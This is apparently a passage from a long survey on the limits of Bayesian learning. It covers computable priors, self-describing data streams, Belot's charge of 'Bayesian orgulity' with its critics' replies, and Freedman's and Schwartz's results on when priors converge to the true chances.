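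Juhl's completeness theorem does not hold for agents with limited computing power, and Juhl calls Bayesianism "inductively incomplete" for them in *Bayesianism and Reliable Scientific Inquiry*. Belot reports Juhl's explanation for the task of naming a program, which is that Bayesian learning there is essentially a form of learning by enumeration. A learner by enumeration goes through a list of hypotheses in order and adopts the first that fits the record. A Bayesian orders the list from most to least plausible and crosses off each hypothesis as soon as an observation contradicts it.

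Self-describing streams show how being computable can prevent a Bayesian from succeeding. A machine can name the right program for such a stream by counting the 0s before the first 1. Suppose Edith is a Bayesian who uses a program to produce a conjecture for every possible finite record. She never names a program that the record contradicts, because she gives it probability zero.

For each number k, a demon can build a stream against Edith that starts with k nonblack ravens and a black one. Before each later raven, he works out what she would conjecture if it were black and if it were nonblack. The two conjectures must be different programs, since one prints a black raven at that point and the other a nonblack one. At least one of them therefore differs from her current one, and he chooses a colour that makes her switch.

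The demon's procedure is computable, so by the Recursion Theorem some stream of this kind is self-describing. On that stream Edith changes her conjecture at every raven and never settles on the right program. The counting machine names the right program at the first black raven and keeps it, because it never checks whether that program agrees with the observations. On a stream that is not self-describing, the machine might keep naming a program that the observations had refuted long ago.

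The argument depends on Edith having a conjecture for every finite record, even one that no self-describing stream could produce. This is a natural requirement for someone who wants to be prepared for any record. An inquirer who already knew that her stream was self-describing could copy the counting machine and would never name a refuted program.

### Rejecting a theory as soon as it is refuted

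Bayesians usually see it as an advantage of conditionalization that a refuted theory gets probability zero at once. Schulte's *Means-Ends Rationality and Categorical Imperatives in Empirical Inquiry* points out that this "consistency principle", which the AGM axioms for revising beliefs also require, can keep a computer from answering a question it could otherwise answer. In the strongest example, from Kelly and Schulte, a theory makes a definite prediction for every observation. Some program is sure to reject the theory if it is false and never to reject it if it is true. But the theory's predictions are so complicated that no formula of whole-number arithmetic defines them, so no program can calculate them.

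A program can test a theory whose predictions it can't derive if the theory predicts observations that can be checked against one another. In this case, each observation has two parts. The first parts encode the answers to an endless series of mathematical questions, starting with whether a given program ever halts. The second parts give the information needed to check these answers, such as the number of steps after which the program halts. The testing program only has to check whether the observations fit together, which it can do without predicting them.

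An answer may have to be checked against a much later observation in the record. Until that observation arrives, the testing program cannot detect that the record already contradicts the theory. Kelly and Schulte stress that more computing time would not remove this delay, because the program needs more data.

A Bayesian must give the theory probability zero as soon as the record contradicts it, even if no one has noticed the contradiction. If she also becomes confident of the theory when it is true, one can work out all its predictions from her probabilities. To find its prediction for the fiftieth observation, for example, one could search all possible records of fifty or more observations for one on which she gives the theory a probability above zero. That record must agree with the theory, so its fiftieth entry is the prediction. If her probabilities were computable, a program could calculate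 the theory's predictions by this search, but no program can calculate them.

The same argument applies to Bayesians far more powerful than any computer. If a Bayesian succeeded on the theory and a formula of arithmetic defined its probabilities, another formula would define the theory's predictions, which is impossible. So a Bayesian whose probabilities are defined by a formula of arithmetic might be able to tell which programs halt, which no computer can do, and still fail on a theory that an ordinary program can test.

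Kelly and Schulte add that each of these Bayesians still gives probability one to finding the truth about the theory. They leave readers to decide whether success on every stream is too much to ask or success with probability one is too little. It is hard to call the stricter standard excessive here, since a computer can meet it. They also say that they don't know whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest behaves like this one. The example needs infinitely many possible observations at each stage. If there are only finitely many, as when a theory fixes the colour of every raven, and a program is sure to refute the theory when it is false, then another program can calculate the theory's predictions.

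Some difficulty remains even if we ask only for success with probability one. In *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners* (1995), Martin and Osherson consider a learner who watches an endless sequence of coin tosses and must find out, with probability one, whether the sequence belongs to a certain set. A learner with unlimited powers can do this by calculating the probability of membership after each toss. Martin and Osherson show that a computable learner should not use this method.

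### Forecasts that approach certainty

To forecast the next raven, a Bayesian machine only has to put a probability on one colour, not identify a hypothesis. Belot says that a prior confidently learns a stream if its probability for the colour that actually comes next approaches 1. Savage's theorem leads Bayesians to expect this kind of success.

No computable prior confidently learns every self-describing stream. For each k, Putnam's construction gives a stream that starts with k 0s and a 1 and then always continues with the colour that the prior makes less probable, according to estimates of its probabilities accurate to 0.05. By the Recursion Theorem, one of these streams is self-describing. On that stream, the prior never gives the next colour a probability above 0.55 after the first black raven.

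The same trick fails against the program that counts the 0s. To choose the next colour, program k would have to compute the counting program's forecast, but the counting program gets its forecast by running program k. Neither would ever finish, so program k would not print a complete stream, and there would be no self-describing stream for the counting program to miss.

Belot proves that computable priors can confidently learn exactly those collections of streams that some always-answering program can learn. Such a program gives a forecast after every finite record, so repeatedly adding the colour it forecasts next extends each record to a complete stream. If the program forecasts every raven in a stream correctly from some point on, that stream is one of these extensions. A single program can list all the extensions, so the streams that an always-answering program learns all belong to a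 list that one program can produce.

A Bayesian can match this by spreading her probability over the list, as Beth did over hers. Whichever stream on the list is actual, the data eventually rule out the differing streams above it, and her forecasts approach certainty. Learning by enumeration can achieve no more than this, even if its program is allowed to get stuck.

It remains to show that a computable Bayesian who learns confidently cannot do better than a program that always answers. The natural way to turn her forecasts into definite answers is to name whichever colour she finds more probable. This can fail if the colours are equally probable, because a program that calculates her forecast as 0.5, then 0.50, then 0.500 can never be sure that a later digit won't show one colour to be more probable.

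Belot avoids this by using a different threshold. For any computable prior there is a computable number, for instance between 0.6 and 0.7, that none of its forecasts equals. One can construct it digit by digit, making it differ from the first forecast in one place, from the second in another, and so on. A program that answers "nonblack" if the forecast for nonblack is above this threshold, and "black" otherwise, always reaches an answer. On any stream where the Bayesian's forecasts approach certainty, the program is right from some point on, so it learns everything she learns confidently.

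### Forecasts that stay near one-half

Bayesians can learn more streams under a weaker standard of success. Belot says a prior diffidently learns a stream if, from some point on, it gives the colour that actually comes next a probability even slightly above 1/2. He proves that for any forecasting program there is a computable prior that always favours the colour the program forecasts.

The construction starts by setting the probability of each colour at 1/2 and running the program. If the program answers "black" after one step, the probability of black becomes 0.51. If it answers after two steps, the probability becomes 0.501, and after three steps 0.5001. An answer that takes a thousand steps changes the forecast only in the 1,001st decimal place. If the program never answers, the forecast stays at exactly 1/2.

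The resulting prior is computable even if the program sometimes runs forever, because running it for about a thousand steps gives the forecast to a thousand decimal places. But nobody can always tell which colour the prior favours, since that would mean waiting for the program to finish, which it may never do.

Applying this construction to the program that counts the 0s yields a Bayesian who learns every self-describing stream, at least in the weak sense that her probability for the correct colour eventually stays above 1/2. If program k takes longer and longer to print each entry, that probability falls back towards 1/2 as the evidence accumulates. A Bayesian who values tickets at their expected payoff would then pay hardly more for one that pays a dollar on the correct colour than for one that pays a dollar on the wrong colour.

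Choosing a cleverer prior does not entirely avoid the problem. Belot shows that, for any margin, if a computable prior's forecasts fall within that margin of 1/2 only finitely often on each stream it learns, then a single program can list all those streams. To learn a set of streams that no single program can list, a computable Bayesian must therefore make forecasts within that margin of 1/2 infinitely often on some of them.

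Self-describing streams may seem contrived, because they depend on an arbitrary way of numbering programs and no natural process encodes the number of its own program. Belot grants that many results in the field exploit such tricks, but his other example does not. Karlis Podnieks showed in 1975 that one program can forecast every computable stream with an error rate that tends to zero. After n ravens, it tests the programs numbered up to log₂ n, running them side by side until it finds one that reproduces the whole record and prints one more entry. It then forecasts that entry.

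The forecaster never reuses a program that has led it to a false forecast, because that program has contradicted the record. It can therefore make at most about twenty false forecasts in a million ravens. It may fail to make a forecast early on, but if program 15 prints the actual stream, it will always make one after about 33,000 ravens.

Belot constructs a computable prior whose forecasts, on every computable stream, are on the right side of 1/2 for all but a vanishing fraction of ravens. By contrast, no program that always answers is sure to do better than random guessing on every computable stream. Even a program that may get stuck without answering cannot, on every computable stream, be right about every raven from some point on. If there were such a program, a demon could always find a continuation of the record after which it would make a forecast. By repeatedly adding such a continuation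 and then a raven of the colour opposite to the forecast, the demon would produce a computable stream on which the program made infinitely many errors.

### Knowing that the record follows a rule

Belot's Bayesian knows that some program prints her stream, and would normally express this by giving probability one to the set of computable streams. The Bayesian who imitates the counting program gives that set probability zero. None of her forecasts is above 0.51, so she gives each possible record of 100 ravens a probability below 10⁻²⁹, and each infinite stream probability zero. There are only countably many computable streams, so by countable additivity their total probability is zero. On every self-describing stream, she forecasts correctly from some point on but remains certain that no program prints the stream.

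The same defect affects any computable prior that gives positive probability to every finite record and probability one to the computable streams. Under such a prior, every finite record is continued by some stream with positive probability, and the forecasts along that stream approach certainty. So any record can be extended to one on which the prior's forecast is visibly different from 1/2.

A program can exploit this by printing k 0s and a 1, then searching the possible continuations until it finds one after which the forecast clearly favours one colour. It prints that continuation, then the opposite colour, and searches again. Each search succeeds, so the program prints an infinite stream for every k. By the Recursion Theorem, one of these streams is self-describing, and on that stream the prior favours the wrong colour infinitely often.

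A computable Bayesian who knows that a program prints her record can therefore learn every self-describing stream, even diffidently, only if her prior ignores this knowledge. The same search fails against the Bayesian who imitates the counting program, because after some records her forecast would be exactly 1/2 forever.

### The cost of always having an answer

Belot's results for Bayesians closely match his results for programs in general. In the table, "yes" means that some forecaster of that kind succeeds.

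| Forecaster | Eventually right about every raven, on every self-describing stream | Errors become vanishingly rare, on every computable stream |
|---|---|---|
| Program that may get stuck | yes | yes |
| Program that always answers | no | no |
| Computable prior whose forecasts must approach certainty | no | no |
| Computable prior that need only favour the right colour | yes | yes |
| Computable prior that need only favour the right colour, but must give probability one to the computable streams | no | not known |

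A computable Bayesian's losses in forecasting therefore come mostly from having to give a definite answer to every possible record. A non-Bayesian program loses just as much under the same requirement, but it can be allowed to leave some records unanswered. A Bayesian cannot, because a computable prior must assign a probability to every finite record, including those she is sure she will never see. The closest she can come to giving no answer is to forecast 1/2, but that is itself an opinion about the ravens and affects how much she believes about the whole stream.

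Whether it is reasonable to demand a program that always answers depends on what the inquirer knows. If she is sure that her stream is self-describing, she loses nothing by using a program that gets stuck on other streams. If she isn't sure, she has good reason to want one that always answers, since she cannot tell a stuck program from a slow one. The last row of the table is a problem for Bayesians in particular, because it concerns what happens when they try to put their knowledge into their priors.

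The failures in naming programs and testing theories have a different cause. The counting machine always has a program to name once it has seen a black raven, and Kelly and Schulte's testing program could answer "true" at every stage until it discovered a contradiction. Both methods succeed because they can keep a hypothesis after the evidence has refuted it. Conditionalization forbids this, so here the loss does come from Bayesianism, though the AGM theory of belief revision forbids it too.

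A Bayesian could reply that keeping a refuted theory is irrational, since a person who gives it positive probability will pay for a bet on it that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker could exploit her only if he noticed the refutation before she did. For Kelly and Schulte's theory, no computable bookmaker can always recognize a refutation as soon as it occurs, because that ability would let him calculate the theory's predictions.

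## Is it arrogant for a Bayesian to be certain of success?

The computable Bayesians who cannot reliably test Kelly and Schulte's theory still assign probability one to finding the truth about it. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that this certainty is a defect in the Bayesian account of rationality. He describes questions on which an open-minded Bayesian must be certain of succeeding but fails on almost every data stream, in one standard mathematical sense of "almost every".

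### Questions that no finite record settles

Belot's questions are about whether the data stream belongs to a countable dense set. A set of streams is dense if every finite record has a continuation in it. The streams with only finitely many nonblack ravens form such a set, because any record can continue with black ravens forever. So do the streams that repeat some finite pattern of colours forever. Every record also has continuations outside any such set, because the set is countable and the record has uncountably many continuations.

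Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any finite record, some further observations would bring the posterior to 1/2 or more and others would bring it below 1/2. Ada is certain that infinitely many ravens are nonblack and Beth is certain of the opposite, so neither is open-minded. Diane, who divided her probability between a fair coin and the streams with finitely many nonblack ravens, is open-minded. A nonblack raven at number m always brings her posterior below 1/2, and m + 1 black ones in a row bring it back above.

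In Belot's terms, a stream flummoxes a prior if it makes the posterior cross 1/2 in both directions forever. The demon described earlier can build such a stream for every open-minded prior. Any other prior stops changing its answer after some record, and the demon can then continue that record so that the answer is false. So no prior has an empty failure set.

The demon can also wait until after the first n ravens to start, whatever their colours, so every finite record has a continuation on which the prior fails. The failure set is therefore dense. It is also infinite, because for every n it contains a continuation of each of the 2ⁿ possible records of n ravens.

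A Bayesian could refuse to be open-minded, but Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* cites a result of Adam Elga's showing that she could then become permanently certain about the infinite future after seeing only finitely many ravens. Suppose that after some record her posterior could never again fall below 1/2. By the convergence theorem, she is certain that it will approach 1 or 0, so she must be certain that it will approach 1, which means that it is already 1.

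### Two ways for a set to be small

Diane fails on a stream if, infinitely often, a nonblack raven at position m is followed by at least m + 1 black ones. If a fair coin decides the colours, the chance that such a run starts after the tenth raven is 1/4096, and after the twentieth about one in four million. The chance that such runs occur infinitely often is zero.

Topology provides another way to judge the size of a set of streams. A set is nowhere dense if every finite record can continue in a way that rules out the whole set. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando compares such a set to a hypothesis that further evidence could refute, whatever the evidence so far. "Every even-numbered raven is black" is an example. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a residual set is one whose complement is meagre.

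The Banach–Mazur game makes these definitions easier to grasp. Two players take turns forever, each adding as many ravens as they like to a record. The first player wins if the resulting infinite record belongs to a chosen set, and otherwise the second player wins. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins.

Suppose the chosen set contains the streams on which the frequency of black ravens approaches 1/2. If 50 of the first 100 ravens are black, the second player can add 400 nonblack ones, which lowers the frequency to 0.1, and then 4,000 black ones, which raises it to 0.9. On each later turn she can push the frequency closer to 0 and then closer to 1, so it never converges. The set is therefore meagre, although a stream in which a fair coin decides each raven's color belongs to it with probability one.

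The second player can beat Diane in the same way. After a record of ten ravens, she adds a nonblack one and then twelve black ones, and she continues similarly on every turn. The set of streams on which Diane succeeds is therefore meagre, and the set on which Diane fails is residual. The strategy works against any open-minded prior, because the second player can always add ravens that bring the posterior to 1/2 or more, and then more that bring it below 1/2.

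| Streams on which | Probability if a fair coin decides the colours | Topological size |
|---|---|---|
| some raven is nonblack | 1 | residual |
| only finitely many ravens are nonblack | 0 | meagre |
| the frequency of black ravens approaches 1/2 | 1 | meagre |
| the frequency of black ravens swings forever, coming ever closer to 0 and to 1 | 0 | residual |
| Diane fails | 0 | residual |

Belot calls a property typical if the streams that have it form a residual set. In this sense, an open-minded prior fails on typical streams, but it gives probability zero to its failure set, the set of streams on which it fails. Belot applies the same notion to priors and finds that, for any particular open-minded prior, such as Diane's, typical priors give probability one to its failure set.

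### Why Belot objects to the certainty

Belot does not blame Bayesians for failing, since the same argument applies to every method that answers "true" or "false" after each raven. Someone who answers "true" whenever the latest raven is black also fails on typical streams, but she can say that she knows of no better method and admit that hers may never settle on the right answer. A Bayesian with Diane's prior must give that possibility probability zero.

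Ada also cannot escape the charge of arrogance by adjusting her prior. She is certain of success with her current prior, and she fails on only countably many streams, those with finitely many nonblack ravens. If she mixed in Beth's prior with a weight of one thousandth, she would reach the truth on all of those streams and still be certain of success, but she would become open-minded, so her failure set would be residual.

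In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot imagines God telling two people in the Garden of Eden that they will spend their time guessing whether the frequency of 1s in an endless binary sequence approaches 1/2. Only one of them will see a sequence for which it does. Belot thinks that any normal person would look for the best available method and still think it might well fail, but this attitude is incoherent on the Bayesian account. He contrasts this with guessing a coin's denomination from its tosses, where a reasonable Bayesian can admit that she will never find out.

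A Bayesian can reply that her certainty of success adds nothing to her other opinions. Zaffora Blando quotes Brian Skyrms's remark that it is inappropriate to ask a Bayesian why she should believe that the real situation lies outside a set of probability zero, since she already believes this by giving the set probability zero. The reply explains why Diane, with her opinions, has to be certain, but not why it would be irrational to hold a more modest opinion.

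Nielsen and Stewart treat this question of permission as central in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*. De Finetti wanted a fair lottery over all the whole numbers to be permissible, not compulsory. Similarly, Belot needs to claim only that it is sometimes permissible to give positive probability to a residual failure set.

Belot argues that the streams in a failure set can't be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, like the possibility that one is a brain in a vat, because the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about which stream is the actual one. He also argues against forbidding open-minded priors on these questions, using the example of Saturn's moon Hyperion. Suppose someone records every second which of two points on its surface is nearer to the centre of Saturn, and wants to know whether the record is periodic. She thinks the motion is probably chaotic but might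 be periodic in some very complicated way. Chaotic motion can imitate a periodic pattern for a long time, so it would be odd to insist that some finite record should settle the question for her, whatever she observes later. Belot adds that a related failure, concerning the calibration of forecasts, affects every prior, open-minded or not.

### Trouble for the Bayesians' rivals

*Objectivity and Bias* also raises a problem for people who judge methods by whether they are guaranteed to converge to the truth, a view Belot associates mainly with Hans Reichenbach. Suppose an ornithologist records the color of each raven she sees and always conjectures that all the later ones will be black. After k ravens, her conjecture is right about the first k, so her conjectures get ever closer to the true stream, whatever it is. By Reichenbach's standard her method is good, and she may believe its conjectures.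 But every conjecture implies that only finitely many ravens are nonblack, and no method is reliable for the question of whether that is so. She is therefore entitled to believe a complete description of the stream but not an obvious consequence of it. Belot compares this to Newton announcing that gravity varies as the inverse square of distance while warning readers not to conclude that it varies inversely as some polynomial of distance.

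This objection targets a weaker standard of reliability than learning theorists usually apply. If infinitely many ravens are nonblack, all of the ornithologist's conjectures are false, and she never settles on the true stream. Her method is therefore not reliable by a standard that requires settling on the truth, so the conflict doesn't arise. Belot replies that no method for identifying the stream would meet so strict a standard. Learning theorists can accept this, since they already grant that some questions have no reliable method.

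People who think there is a single rational response to any body of evidence face a different difficulty. Belot shows that no method for one of these questions is best. Given any method, one can choose a stream on which it fails and build a new method that gives the right answer for that stream as long as the record matches it, and otherwise copies the old method. The new method succeeds wherever the old one did and on one more stream, and it can always be improved in the same way.

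These results also do not depend on allowing every possible sequence of 1s and 0s. In Belot's other example, an inquirer learns, a few at a time, the strengths of the waves that make up a smooth curve on a circle, and must say whether only finitely many of those strengths are nonzero. Again no method is reliable, even though every curve is smooth. Belot proves only a weaker result about size in this setting, which is that any method that can always change its answer fails on an uncountable, dense set of curves.

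### What finite records can tell apart

Huttegger argues that Belot's objection depends on taking infinite streams too literally. Nobody ever sees a whole infinite stream, and Huttegger treats them as convenient stand-ins for long finite records with no fixed upper limit. If a prior gives positive probability to every finite record, the streams on which it succeeds are dense too, so every finite record has some continuations on which the prior succeeds and others on which it fails. Diane therefore could never tell from her data which kind of stream she is in.

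Huttegger uses a construction that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1948, which treats two claims as the same if the prior gives probability zero to their differing in truth value. Single infinite data streams of probability zero then disappear. The failure set, which contains the streams on which the Bayesian doesn't converge to the truth, becomes the same as a contradiction, so the convergence theorem holds without exceptions. Huttegger grants that this may look like sweeping the failure set deeper under the carpet, but replies that the construction is meant to ignore differences that no finite observation can detect.

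The construction does not quite remove the differences that no finite record can detect. No finite record can distinguish "only finitely many ravens are nonblack" from its negation, yet Diane's version keeps them apart because she gives each probability 1/2. Ada's version identifies the first with a contradiction because she gives it probability 0. Huttegger acknowledges that priors with different sets of probability zero lead to different structures. The prior therefore determines which differences disappear, and a critic who doubts that a Bayesian may ignore her failure set has no reason to accept that the construction has eliminated it.

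Thinking in finite terms does make the Bayesian look less arrogant, though. The theorem requires certainty about the limit but allows doubt about any particular date. Before seeing any ravens, Diane gives a probability of about 2 per cent to being on the wrong side of 1/2 after ten of them, and about 0.06 per cent after twenty. Someone much more modest could give probability 0.6 to all ravens being black, and 0.4 to the first billion being black and all the rest nonblack. At the millionth raven, she would still give a probability of 0.4 to being wrong. Under countable additivity, however, this probability cannot stay above any fixed positive level forever.

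Huttegger also objects that nobody can be open-minded about everything, since no prior gives every stream a positive probability. And closed-mindedness can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that the ravens' colours depend on a coin whose bias is an unknown fraction, and gives every fraction from 0 to 1 a positive probability. Once she has seen a black raven and a nonblack one, she is certain that both kinds will keep appearing forever. Huttegger sees nothing wrong with her prior, and it is hard to disagree if she has good reason to think the colours depend on such a coin. But Belot needs only some cases in which an inquirer has no such reason, and Hyperion is a plausible one.

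### Does topological size matter?

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, argue that topological size is a bad guide to what people should believe. They read Belot as forbidding priors that give probability one to a meagre set, and perhaps as requiring every meagre set to have probability zero. The stricter rule would require everyone to be certain that the frequency of black ravens will swing forever between close to 0 and close to 1. The milder rule would still exclude the coin prior, which gives probability one to a frequency that approaches 1/2. They call such conditions self-defeating. In their view, a modest scientist is one whose opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve disputes with rivals.

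The argument is decisive against those rules. Nielsen and Stewart agree that the rules are implausible, but deny that Belot needs them. Someone can think it permissible to doubt one's own success on a residual set without thinking it obligatory, and can regard the coin prior as rational for somebody tossing a coin.

Even after the correction, nobody has explained when or why a person's confidence should follow topological size, a doubt that Nielsen and Stewart share. Belot uses topological size because the streams come with a natural notion of closeness but no natural probabilities. Two streams are close if they agree for a long time, so topological size doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. He also points out that Bayesian statisticians have long been wary of priors that fail for topologically typical hypotheses. Huttegger replies that closeness and rational belief are different subjects,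 and that nothing connects them in the way Belot's argument requires.

Belot's argument would be considerably weaker without topology. He could still say that every prior has an infinite, dense failure set of probability zero. But every countably additive prior gives probability zero to infinitely many streams, and the fair-coin prior gives probability zero to every individual stream. If that alone were arrogant, almost any opinion about an endless sequence would be arrogant. To support the charge, Belot needs some sense in which the failure set is too large to ignore.

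Zaffora Blando works out how often such failures occur. If a prior gives positive probability to every finite record, then for every hypothesis that is decidable in the limit, it succeeds on a residual set of streams. A Bayesian's confidence therefore agrees with the topological verdict on these questions, but the two can differ on harder ones. For any computable prior that gives positive probability to every finite record, there are harder questions on which it succeeds only on a meagre set. For Ada, one such question is whether the frequency of black ravens approaches 1/2. She is certain that it does, whatever she sees, so she is wrong on every stream where it doesn't. The problem therefore affects both closed-minded and open-minded priors.

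The first of these results is less reassuring than it sounds. Ada can never learn that all ravens are black, but she fails on only one stream, so by the topological standard she succeeds almost everywhere. The prior in the earlier example that became certain of a nonblack even-numbered raven without ever seeing one also meets this standard. The set of streams on which every even-numbered raven is black is meagre, so a method can fail to learn this truth on all of them and still count as typically successful. Learning theorists want a method to succeed whether a hypothesis is true or false, and topological size is a poor measure of that.

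### Humility without countable additivity

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that a person may doubt her own success, which he says countable additivity rules out. A Bayesian who denies that rationality requires countable additivity can treat even extreme humility as permissible. The stubborn ornithologist's posterior for "all ravens are black" stays at 1/2 if the hypothesis is true. She is already humble, because she gives probability 1/2 to her posterior staying there.

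In Elga's own example, which concerns the hypothesis that the frequency of some result approaches 0.9, the agent is certain that she will end up convinced of the wrong answer. Flora has a prior with this property. She gives probability 1/2 to each of two stories about the ravens. In one, each raven has a 0.9 chance of being black until some changeover, and a 0.1 chance afterwards. In the other, the chances are reversed. She thinks the changeover is equally likely to come at any position, so she gives each position probability zero.

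Flora is therefore always certain that the changeover still lies ahead. If 90 of the first 100 ravens are black, the odds on the first story are 9⁸⁰ to 1, so she is nearly certain that the frequency will eventually approach 0.1. But after the changeover, the later ravens come to outweigh the earlier ones, and she favors the wrong story. She knows before she starts that if the frequency really approaches 0.9, she will become surer and surer that it will approach 0.1.

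Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, deny that such a person is modest. They call a stream deceptive for a hypothesis if the posterior approaches certainty in the wrong answer. The agent cannot tell this certainty from certainty that tracks the truth, and she acts on both in the same way. Flora's case supports their view. After 100 ravens, she would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the frequency approaches 0.1. She expects to abandon this opinion later for a false one, but she only doubts her future opinions, so her doubts never make her more cautious about a bet she is offered now.

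Cisewski and colleagues object that Elga's example is modest about one hypothesis but immodest about the related question of whether the frequency approaches any limit. Belot raises a similar objection in *Objectivity and Bias*, where he discusses Elga's proposal together with Brian Weatherson's. Weatherson represents a person's opinion by a set of priors instead of one, and someone with such a set need not be certain of success. Belot calls both results encouraging but insufficient. Someone in the Garden of Eden can't choose a modest prior for each question as it comes up, because she needs a single state of opinion before she knows which questions God will ask.

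Nielsen and Stewart come close to meeting this demand. They prove that a single finitely additive prior can give positive probability to each of its residual failure sets. One way to build such a prior is to mix an ordinary prior with a peculiar one that gives every set in the mixture's domain probability one or zero. For each set and its complement, the construction selects one to get probability one, and it always selects the residual set if there is one. The peculiar prior predicts one particular sequence of colours, giving probability one to each finite initial run of it.

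Gong and colleagues show what happens when someone with such a mixture observes ravens. Suppose the peculiar component has a weight of 1/10 and the ordinary one is Ursula's prior, which spreads its probability evenly over all the biases of a coin. This person starts with a probability of 1/10 that the frequency will swing forever between values close to 0 and close to 1. As soon as one raven differs from the predicted sequence, which can happen with the first raven, the peculiar component drops out and her probability for endless swinging falls to zero for good. If the frequency does swing forever anyway, she will be certain that it doesn't.

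Nielsen and Stewart's other construction avoids this sudden loss of modesty. They show that any assignment of probabilities to finite records can be extended to a finitely additive prior that gives every residual set probability one. Someone could therefore share all of Ada's forecasts, giving the next raven a probability of 1/2 of being black whatever the colors of the earlier ones, and be certain that the frequency of black ravens will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Gong and colleagues object that this person can never learn otherwise. If the frequency stayed within a thousandth of 1/2 from the ten-thousandth raven to the billionth, she would be exactly as certain as before that the swings would eventually come.

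## Does an open-minded prior find the truth about chances?

Belot's questions concern the data stream itself. Scientists more often ask about the chances behind a stream, such as how strongly a coin favours heads. No method can answer such a question correctly on every stream, because a fair coin could land heads on exactly one toss in three forever. Any sensible person watching would become sure it was biased.

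The strongest guarantee an inquirer can ask for is success with chance one, whichever hypothesis about the chances is true. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis is true, the posterior concentrates ever more tightly around it with chance one. For example, if a coin's bias is 0.6, the posterior probability of every interval around 0.6, however narrow, must approach 1 with chance one. A prior is called consistent if it is consistent at every hypothesis under consideration.

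The version of the convergence theorem for chances that Joseph Doob proved in the late 1940s guarantees only that a Bayesian gives probability one to the set of hypotheses at which her prior is consistent. Quentin, who is sure that a coin is fair, has a prior that satisfies the theorem but is consistent only at a bias of 1/2. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, finds Doob's theorem satisfactory if nature draws the hypothesis at random from a known distribution. If the hypothesis is fixed and unknown, an inquirer needs to know at which hypotheses her prior is inconsistent.

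### Coins and dice

A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. For a coin, a neighbourhood is an interval around the bias. A prior has full support if every hypothesis is in its support. Ursula, who spreads her credence evenly over all biases, has a prior with full support, even though she gives each exact bias probability zero. The support of Paula's prior contains only the two biases she considers, 0.5 and 0.9.

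Freedman proved that when an experiment has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support. Ursula's prior is therefore consistent, as is any prior that gives positive probability to every interval of biases.

Suppose someone gives the biases between 0.49 and 0.51 a total prior probability of one in a million, and a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. That record is about 0.82 times as probable if the bias is 0.51 as if the coin is fair, but only about a billionth as probable if the bias is 0.6. The posterior odds are therefore already about 600 to 1 that the bias is between 0.49 and 0.51 rather than below 0.4 or above 0.6, and after 1,000 more balanced tosses they are in the hundreds of billions to 1. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) gives sharp bounds on how tightly the posterior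 gathers around the observed frequencies for a die with any number of sides. These bounds hold for every sequence of throws, so chance matters only because the observed frequencies might not match the true chances.

### Flocks of any size

Greta counts the ravens in each flock she meets and wants to know how often flocks of each size occur. She sets no upper limit on the size. A neighbourhood of a hypothesis now contains all the hypotheses that give nearly the same chance as it does to each flock size up to some particular number.

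Freedman showed that having the truth in the prior's support is not enough in a problem like Greta's. For any true hypothesis that gives infinitely many sizes a positive chance, and any false hypothesis, some prior has the true one in its support and yet, with chance one, leads to certainty in the false one. In one of his examples, translated into flocks, a quarter of flocks are lone ravens, a quarter of the rest are pairs, a quarter of the remainder are trios, and so on, but the Bayesian becomes certain that the fraction is three-quarters at every step.

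A simple prior shows how this can happen. Greta gives probability 1/2 to the false hypothesis and divides the other half among hypotheses that have the true proportions for flocks up to some maximum size and rule out anything larger. The hypotheses with maximum sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on get shares proportional to 1/10², 1/10⁴, 1/10⁸, 1/10¹⁶ and so on, where each number is the square of the one before. The truth, which has no maximum flock size, is in the support of this prior because a hypothesis with a high enough maximum is as close to the truth as one likes.

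After 100 flocks, about 25 of which were lone ravens, the evidence favours the true proportions over the false ones by a factor of about 9¹⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁵. But the largest of 100 flocks usually has at least 16 birds, which refutes every hypothesis that sets the maximum flock size below 16. The nearly right hypotheses that survive had a combined prior of less than 1 in 10⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. Greta is therefore practically certain that three-quarters of flocks are lone ravens, although only about a quarter of the flocks she has seen were. More data will not help, because each new record size refutes more of the nearly right hypotheses, and the combined prior of those that remain shrinks much faster than the evidence for them grows.

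If Greta had used shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the surviving hypotheses would have had a combined prior of about 1 in 65,000. The evidence would easily have outweighed a prior that small, and she would have found the truth. Freedman traces such failures to a prejudice about the tails, meaning the chances of the very large sizes. At any time an inquirer has seen only finitely many sizes, but her prior includes opinions about all of them.

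In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that prevents this. Each false hypothesis loses ground to the true one at an average rate per observation equal to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Greta's false hypothesis loses by a factor of nine per flock. Schwartz's condition is that, for every rate above zero, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses that lose more slowly than that. However small their prior probability, these hypotheses eventually overtake any rival that loses faster. With finitely many outcomes, every hypothesis close enough to the truth loses slowly, so it is enough for the truth to be in the prior's support. Greta's hypotheses with a maximum size are close to the truth, but a single flock larger than a hypothesis's maximum refutes it outright. The condition is not necessary, since Greta's prior fails to meet it even with the shares that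 lead her to the truth.

### Priors that succeed

Freedman proved in 1965 that when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, typical priors, in Belot's topological sense, have full support but are consistent only on a meagre set of hypotheses. The doubts about topological size as a guide to belief apply here too. Even so, this case is more embarrassing for Bayesians than the question of whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack. No method decides that question, but some priors are sure to solve Greta's problem, and most, in the topological sense, fail to.

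Freedman called the successful priors "tail-free." To construct one, we start with a stick that represents all flocks. We break off a random fraction for lone ravens, a random fraction of what is left for pairs, a random fraction of the remainder for trios, and so on. We draw each fraction independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1.

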